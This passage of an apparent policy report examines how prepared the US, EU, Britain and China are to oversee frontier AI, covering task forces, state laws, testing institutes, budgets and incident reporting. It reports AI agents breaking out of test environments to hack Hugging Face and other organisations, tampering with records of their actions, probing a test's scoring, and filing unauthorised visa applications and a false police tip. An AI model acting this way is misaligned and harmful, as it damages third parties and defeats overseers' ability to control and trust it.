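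Five days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Its first case came at once, when Anthropic reported that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. On 9 October the Force's leaders said in a statement that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the leaders did not explain in the statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

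About a week later, Clayton said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter includes the question of whether to require reporting. So the demand of 9 October came from powerful officials but had no new law behind it. Companies still have reasons to obey. One of the Force's vice chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible".

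The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to make recommendations. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first formal meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing, which are also voluntary. The Justice Department then set up a task force in November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It therefore deals with misuse and does little about systems that act on their own.

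### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, most of AI developers' binding duties come from state laws. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and to report on each new model when they release it. They must also send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models, which few other laws anywhere require.

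The definitions are narrow, though. Under California's law as passed in 2025, loss of control over a model counted as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it caused death or bodily injury. A model that deceived its developer could also count, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, but they tried to tamper with records of their actions, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

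California normally gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom wants to shorten the deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Because the deadline runs from discovery, shortening it will not help if the company notices late. Hoefer (2026) describes a late discovery in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, and the police heard in early October.

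The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the smallest subject to the full set of duties, takes in $1 million in less than a day. The lawsuit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November, over cyberattacks by its agents, may matter more than any fine under the frontier law. If it succeeds, developers will have to take into account the cost of the damage their systems do. Hinton thinks lawsuits come too late. He says in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* that thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, showed why it is wrong to release a product first and rely on lawsuits afterwards.

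New York's law resembles California's but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, and it takes effect in January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. That law concerns systemic harm, which is missing from much of the federal debate about hacking and rogue agents.

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers in the table. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the largest models must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European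 market, a power that no US agency has under any measure in the table.

Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Its record with online platforms suggests a full case will take a long time. It opened its first formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for platforms, in December 2023, and announced its first fine two years later. Frontier developers release several models in that time. Models on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

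Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued in October that the AI Act is enough. Her case is good for products, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and several of this year's incidents happened during tests. Vesti.bg reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including taking over a German website. Whether the Act applies to such an incident may depend on whether the same model was already on sale in Europe. Some developers have narrowed this gap by signing a code of practice in which they promise to assess risks throughout a model's life.

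Meanwhile the EU has loosened other parts of the Act, though the rules for frontier models remain. Just Security attributes this to complaints of overregulation and to late technical standards. For example, duties that protect job applicants from discrimination by screening systems were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027.

### Britain and China

The Labour Party won Britain's 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, Britain has no such law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the developers' agreement.

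In late November an apparently AI-aided cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", according to an opinion piece in Mint. Ordinary criminal law already covers people who carry out such an attack, but British ministers have no legal power to examine or hold back the model the attackers used.

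China has had binding rules for public chatbots and similar services since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules forbid discrimination and output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and they protect personal data. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks.

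Unlike American regulators, Chinese regulators can stop a product before launch. But China's 2023 rules are mainly meant to control information and protect users. They exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use, where loss of control might begin.

### How fair is the charge of "little defence"?

The criticism that governments are unprepared is fairest for models that developers are still training or using internally. California requires some reporting at that stage, and companies can promise more, but none of the measures in the table lets a public authority refuse a training run. If Bengio is right that the danger now arises well before release, most of governments' legal authority applies too late.

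The charge that governments are unprepared is too strong for products on the European market. The Commission can examine and restrict them, and a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would hurt any developer. Bengio himself has recommended the AI Act as a possible model for other countries, according to *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says* (Hersey, 2025). The charge is also too strong for misuse, because hacking, fraud and terrorism were crimes before AI. The June order directs US prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

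Voluntary measures have also produced some information. Anthropic itself told the US government about the visa applications, and METR's findings about faster research came from an inspection that Anthropic invited. In both cases, though, the company controlled what the public learned and when. A government that wants to compare developers, or learn what a less cooperative one is doing, needs the legal power to require information from them.

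### The race with China

InfoCom reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying that China could catch up. The concern is reasonable, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, as a company would, and may also lose military advantages. It doesn't settle whether rival states could slow down together.

Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, so that American companies have enough of a lead to develop their models more carefully. His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but his reasoning holds regardless, because a larger lead does leave more time for testing if the companies use it for that.

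The administration's chip policy fits badly with its argument. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. In November the department also acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Even so, a government worried above all about losing its lead would be unlikely to have offered its rival so many chips.

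The race is also a weak reason to refuse modest rules. Mandatory incident reporting takes staff time but hardly slows research, and China has competed while requiring security assessments for AI services offered to the public. The race is a much stronger reason to reject a pause or a licence that takes many months to get.

European governments worry about falling behind both countries. France and Germany have sought to weaken the AI Act for fear that it would hold back their technology sectors, and Trump's administration has warned other governments against regulating American technology companies, according to The Logic. Bengio blames the change of mood on lobbying, and cites Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Silicon Valley donors to support candidates favourable to AI. Industry pressure seems to have shortened the review period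 in the June order. But Trump was already sympathetic to the industry, since he sees AI as essential to competition with other countries and to the stock market.

### Who may regulate?

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It has become the main obstacle to a national AI law, because many Republicans and developers want any such law to replace the states' rules.

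A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The White House (2026) has also proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but Congress has not enacted it.

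There is a sensible case for a single national rule. The same model serves users in every state, and 50 different sets of duties could cost developers a great deal without making anyone safer. National security is also a federal responsibility. But if Congress preempted the states without imposing equally strong duties of its own, it would remove the only binding rules that American frontier developers face at home.

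A compromise, which Amodei supports, would make federal law a minimum that states may exceed. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state laws. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the change. Under this compromise, developers would still face different rules in different states, though they could build one compliance system around the strictest.

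### Voters and the next Congress

An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI has been developing too fast. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, adds that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize human control of AI.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and they will hold 30 of the 50 governorships. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and in one exit poll 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one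 who feared losing control of AI. The result is strong evidence that voters want politicians to do something about the industry, but weaker evidence that they want the laws Hinton and Bengio propose.

The new Democratic majorities take office in January 2027, and Trump can veto what they pass. To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills can be blocked in the Senate unless 60 senators support them, so even a bill Trump was willing to sign would need four Republican votes there. The Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs. Leaders of both parties in the House already support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

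Some Republicans would probably help. MeriTalk reports that Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer in November to require government review of powerful models. But Democrats disagree among themselves about how far to go, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI that would take over part of their work. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. California's legislature returns on 7 December and already has the recommendations of Newsom's panel.

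### What moves a government to act?

According to Vesti.bg, Bengio told the Guardian in September that he was more optimistic than many observers because public opinion was changing. He compared the debate over AI with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and expected governments to act quickly once they saw the danger to public safety.

The first weeks of the pandemic only partly support him. Alarm made most governments act eventually, but often late. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, yet England did not go into lockdown until late March, when the virus had already spread widely. South Korea did better because, after a 2015 outbreak of a related virus, it had changed its law to let officials approve new tests in an emergency. They approved the first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, five days after the WHO's declaration.

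Hinton expects an accident to push governments to act. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, he compares this summer's incidents with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, and expects an AI equivalent of Chernobyl by the end of 2027. By that he means an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks people would recover and that the attack would make the world's leaders take the risk seriously. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he makes an exception for Trump.

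His date is a guess, and he assumes that society can survive the accident and learn from it. The history of nuclear power offers some support for the rest of his forecast. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires states to warn one another of nuclear accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then issued no new operating licences for most of a year and put permanent inspectors at every plant. Within nine months, the industry set up its own inspection body, which supporters of self-regulation often cite as a success.

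That body worked alongside a regulator that could shut a plant down. Congress had required nuclear operators to hold a federal licence since 1954, 25 years before the accident, so officials could stop issuing licences without a new law. After this summer's AI incidents, the White House told companies that reporting was mandatory and gave a task force 120 days to work out the rules.

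## Do public bodies have the people, money and access to do the job?

Britain has a strong public body for testing frontier AI, but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. The European Union has such a law but few specialists to enforce it. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has a small testing office whose findings nobody has to act on. More money would help all three, but it would not give the British or American body a right to access developers' models.

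### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models and studies how to make them safer. It is part of Britain's science ministry, DSIT, which reports a budget for the institute of £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million for each of the following four years. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, the trade association for British technology firms. That would raise the institute's planned budget for those four years by half.

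The institute can pay more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance, though a frontier developer can easily offer twice as much, plus shares. It can also use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, which other British researchers also use. Those chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but testing a finished one takes much less computing power, and much of the testing runs on the developer's own machines.

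The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. So when testers find that a new closed model can break into computers, governments and other defenders may have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download an open model with similar skills.

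Developers use the institute's findings too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses the institute found. Ministers also listen to the institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and on 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports the letter's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

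### The block on British access

Developers let the institute test unreleased models voluntarily, and in September 2026 it emerged that they also needed the American government's consent. The Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

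On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed a measure to stop AI developers sharing models. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the original measure as a request, so the companies may have complied without a legal order. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, confirmed it the next day and credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome was.

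The administration may have had a reasonable motive, since every extra group with access to a model that can hack adds some risk of a leak. But the episode shows how little control Britain has over its own testing capacity. The institute kept its staff and budget throughout, yet for a time it could not examine one of the models it most needed to see. A British law requiring access would help the institute if a company were reluctant, but would not help much if a foreign government told the company to refuse.

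Dependence on developers' goodwill may also affect how the institute behaves when it does have access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. If the institute criticises a developer harshly, or asks ministers for powers over that developer, it risks annoying the people who decide whether it gets access to the next model.

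### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

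Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer's ratio is slightly lower, at almost six to one, because it counts a government loan that brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

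CAISI has capable staff. Transformer writes that the office is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety. Its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, demonstrates the team's ability. When CAISI's testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. CAISI could run the test without anyone's permission because DeepSeek had published its models' weights.

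A damaging report on a Chinese rival also suited the administration. Reports on American models are a harder test of CAISI's independence, and in June 2026 the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments. In 2025 OpenAI had credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in an agent, and OpenAI then fixed them. But CAISI's access depends on agreements that do not legally bind the companies, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* when the first ones were signed.

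The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the office as acting director. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention.

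CAISI had no legal role in the government's decision on Mythos and Fable earlier in 2026, and a larger budget would not have given it one. The Commerce Department used export controls to block the two Anthropic models. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days before, but Transformer reports that its work had little influence. The outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks.

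A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. This would make it harder for a future president to close the office, and recruits could expect their jobs to last. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. According to Transformer, House rules capped the sum at $20 million. The bill would mostly give CAISI more stability in its present work, and would not require developers to submit their models.

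### The EU AI Office

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the European Commission, so it has the access that the other two bodies lack. If documents do not settle a question, the office can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units had 71 people in total when enforcement of the new AI Act rules began in August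 2026, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available during 2027.

Even with every new post filled, the two units would have about 110 people. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is an advocate's estimate, but the Commission's experience with online platforms suggests the concern about staffing is sound. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act took two years to reach its first fine, even though it had a larger staff to draw on and years of experience in competition law.

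Hiring at the EU AI Office is slow partly because of the Commission's rules. Staff must be EU citizens, and managers feel some pressure to balance 27 nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told the publication that the pool of European AI specialists was very small anyway. The office does not yet appear to have a public record of model tests like those of the British and American bodies. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

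### What do the budget comparisons prove?

When the *Science* article by Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors appeared in May 2024, the University of Oxford illustrated its call for better-funded institutions by comparing the US institute (now CAISI), which had $10 million a year, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had $6.7 billion. The figures were about right, but the ratio of 670 to 1 exaggerates the gap. The FDA also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco, and only about a third of its money goes to human drugs. Company fees cover nearly half of its budget. The US institute tested models and wrote guidance, but had no products to approve.

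The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a closer comparison because it watches a small number of very complex installations. In fiscal 2024 it had about $944 million, most of which it recovered in fees, and the country had 94 working reactors. That comes to roughly $10 million per reactor, as much as CAISI had for the whole of frontier AI. (The commission also oversees fuel plants and radioactive materials, so it spends somewhat less on each reactor than this suggests.)

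CAISI looks even smaller next to an AI developer. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, it would spend CAISI's annual allocation in six and a half hours and the British institute's in a little over two days.

A regulator does not have to match that spending. The FDA makes companies pay for the large trials that show whether a drug works, rather than running them itself, and employs people who can tell a good trial from a bad one. If governments likewise required developers to prove that their systems were safe, they would need far fewer testers than if they had to find every danger themselves. A legislature therefore cannot use the ratio to decide how much to spend, though the ratio does show that a public body could not repeat a developer's work or outbid it for researchers.

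It is hard to believe that the money is unavailable. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. That is about 40 times the allocation for CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department. The White House proposed cutting $993 million from NIST in 2027, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*, though Congress has largely ignored such proposals before.

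A better way to set a budget is to start from the work testers must do. The June executive order gives officials at most 30 days with a model, and agents make it harder to test thoroughly in that time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers who do not look at every step the agent took could miss a serious mistake. A single long task can involve thousands of steps, so reviewing several new models a year this way takes a sizeable permanent staff, even with software to help.

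### Who would respond in an emergency?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides much of the American capacity to respond to an AI-driven cyberattack. It helps federal agencies, hospitals, power companies and local governments defend their computers. CISA began 2025 with about 3,400 employees and ended it with about 2,400. The White House proposed cutting the agency's budget for 2027 by another $707 million, more than a quarter of its current budget.

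Senators instead proposed on 12 November to give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, MeriTalk reports. Their proposal includes more than $60 million to fill critical posts, and would keep at least ten regional offices and a cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory. Another $5 million or more would pay for AI-assisted testing of civilian agencies' defences. If Congress agrees, CISA will stop shrinking, but $60 million will not replace a thousand people, and experienced staff who have left for private firms may not want to return.

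It is less clear who would be in charge. A 2016 presidential directive divided the response to a major cyberattack among several agencies. The FBI pursues the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security (now mainly through CISA) helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies analysis. This works reasonably well when there is a criminal or a foreign state to pursue. But if an American company's own AI agents have escaped from a test, the urgent task is to make the company shut them down and preserve the records, and the directive was not written for that situation.

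Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, is the obvious person to coordinate a response, but he does not command CISA or the FBI, and the Force is still working on its recommendations. No single official was clearly in charge during the scramble over Mythos and Fable, which is the closest thing to a rehearsal so far. In a real emergency the president could appoint someone, but that person would start without a practised plan.

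Britain normally gives one ministry the lead in a crisis and coordinates the others through a Cabinet Office committee. It is also spending more on cyber defence. The autumn Budget provided £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to look for exposed systems and vulnerabilities. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The government then had little time to repair them. Burnham said Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November, the month of the attack on the work and pensions ministry, than in the previous six months combined.

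These preparations mostly concern hacking. Health agencies would have to handle an outbreak caused by an AI-designed pathogen, and they would need quite different skills. Britain has begun to prepare with a £165 million biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory. According to techUK, the initiative will also get up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers need access to the models to study their capabilities, but the companies' contribution could be worth more than the government's, which leaves another public body relying on the companies' generosity.

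### Public money for safety research

Better-staffed institutes would still lack reliable methods for testing and controlling advanced systems. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues therefore asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. They wanted safety spending to be comparable with spending on new capabilities, but they did not derive the one-third figure from a calculation, so it works better as a statement of priorities than as a precise target.

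Britain is far from that target, though its exact share is hard to measure. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. AISI's planned budget for the same period is £240 million, or £360 million with the new money. If all £360 million counted as safety research, it would be about 18 per cent of the combined total, while a third would be about £650 million. The true share could be higher, because UKRI also funds some relevant work, such as making AI systems explain their reasoning.

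Canada and Germany have granted up to C$300 million to one project, Bengio's LawZero. That is roughly 20 times what CAISI gets in a year, though LawZero will spend it over a longer period. LawZero (2026) says the money will pay for researchers, a new office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to monitor AI agents and stop dangerous actions, which BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* compares to babysitting.

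Bengio has an obvious interest here, but he could reasonably answer that he founded LawZero because he believed in the approach, and that he is unlikely to get rich from a non-profit. The larger worry is that so much money depends on one unproven idea, since nobody has yet shown that a system without goals can be capable enough to supervise the best agents. Ministers also had motives besides safety. Both governments stressed sovereignty in their statements, meaning AI under the two countries' own control, and a project can achieve that without making American or Chinese models any safer.

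### How can governments get the experts they need?

Researchers have done little rigorous work on how governments acquire AI expertise in particular, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

The most direct approach is to change the rules on pay and hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Ordinary US civil service pay stops just short of $200,000, but Congress has made exceptions elsewhere. Since 2016, the FDA has been able to pay scarce specialists up to $400,000, the president's salary. How agencies choose people also matters. In two US pilots in 2019, working specialists assessed applicants for technical posts instead of the usual personnel staff. Both pilots led to appointments, whereas about half of ordinary competitive recruitments had ended without one.

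Governments can lose new AI staff soon after hiring them. After President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the US government hired more than 200 AI specialists in about nine months. In early 2025, the new administration dismissed staff who were still on probation, including some of these specialists. Candidates who remember that, or Burns's four days at CAISI, may reasonably want job security as well as a good salary.

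Kratsios favours "tours of duty", in which specialists from industry or universities work for the government for a limited time. This brings in people who know the latest methods but would never spend a whole career in public service. In 2013, for example, engineers on loan from technology companies helped to fix the US government's failing health insurance website within about two months. Judging frontier models, however, is ongoing work, and each departing specialist takes away knowledge that is still needed. Specialists who expect to return to a developer may also treat it leniently.

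Governments can also rely on outside testers. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind a bill for mandatory reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing, according to MeriTalk. Developers can limit what these testers see, or stop using them. Governments also need expertise of their own to buy it from others. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis and colleagues, 2020), a study of US federal contracts, found that more competent government offices had fewer delays and smaller cost overruns.

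The strongest evidence on outside testing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in which some factories got an auditor chosen at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much simpler than judging an AI model, but the temptation to please a paying client is the same. Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the results.

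## What would governments need to know, and how would they find out?

To prevent harm from frontier AI, a government needs to know which models exist, what they can do, how developers use them before release, and when one goes wrong. Several models went wrong in 2026, and the dates of those incidents suggest how little governments could see.

### What governments could know in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by an autonomous system. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Officials who relied on public statements therefore learned of the attack three days after it ended, and of its probable source eight days after it ended.

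The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a more powerful unreleased model. To test their hacking skills, OpenAI had removed their safeguards and was running them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Nobody told them to attack another company. The newsletter explains the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR, an outside investigator, revised that explanation about five weeks later, in late August. After examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning, it concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

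The competitor's accidental breach prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. It found that its models had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April, and disclosed this on 30 July. Anthropic had missed these break-ins for up to three months.

The delay was similar in Australia. On 18 June, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

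Authorities could require very little in either case. Most data breach laws put the duty to report on the victim, which in the Medicare case was the government. European data protection law, for example, gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of the personal data it holds, and Australia's law also puts the duty on the holder of the data. These laws work badly when the victim has noticed nothing and the attacker's developer has all the records.

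Laws for developers did not help much more in July. It was unclear whether California's law covered the Hugging Face breach, and New York's had not taken effect. The EU already required developers to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August, and the stronger of the two models was not on the market. The FBI could investigate the breach as a crime and get a warrant for the records, but only once it knew which company to approach.

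### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed attempt so far to give the US government this information. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a statement released by Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

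The July text sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the one before:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on each new model by the day it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also register, publish and follow a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, and regularly send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
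- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also pay a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously.

The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a detailed and mostly friendly critique, estimates that the top group contains about five companies. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Canary Institute points out that the bill provides no money for this office, which would be a serious weakness given how few experts the Commerce Department has.

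### Registration

Officials can use a register to find out which companies to watch and whom to call. Under the July text, a large developer would have to list its owners, its offices and three contacts, but not its models. It would pay $10,000 for each day it operated a frontier model without a current entry.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, or once it becomes clear that it will. Officials can therefore learn about a model while the developer is still training it.

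In July, an American register of companies would have given investigators a short list of people to phone, which might have reduced the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery. A register of models would also have shown officials that OpenAI was testing a more powerful model, but neither register would have shown that the test environment was leaky.

Registers based on computing power also become outdated as training grows more efficient. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that training efficiency was improving by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations with 4 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.6 × 10²⁵ the year after that, both below the American threshold. The July text would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The Canary Institute wants to reverse this, and the efficiency gains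 support its position.

### Incident reports

Incident-reporting rules put the burden on the company that has the records. The main laws and proposals differ in how quickly the company must report and in whether they cover models still being tested.

| Measure | Status | Deadline | Would it cover a model under test? |
|---|---|---|---|
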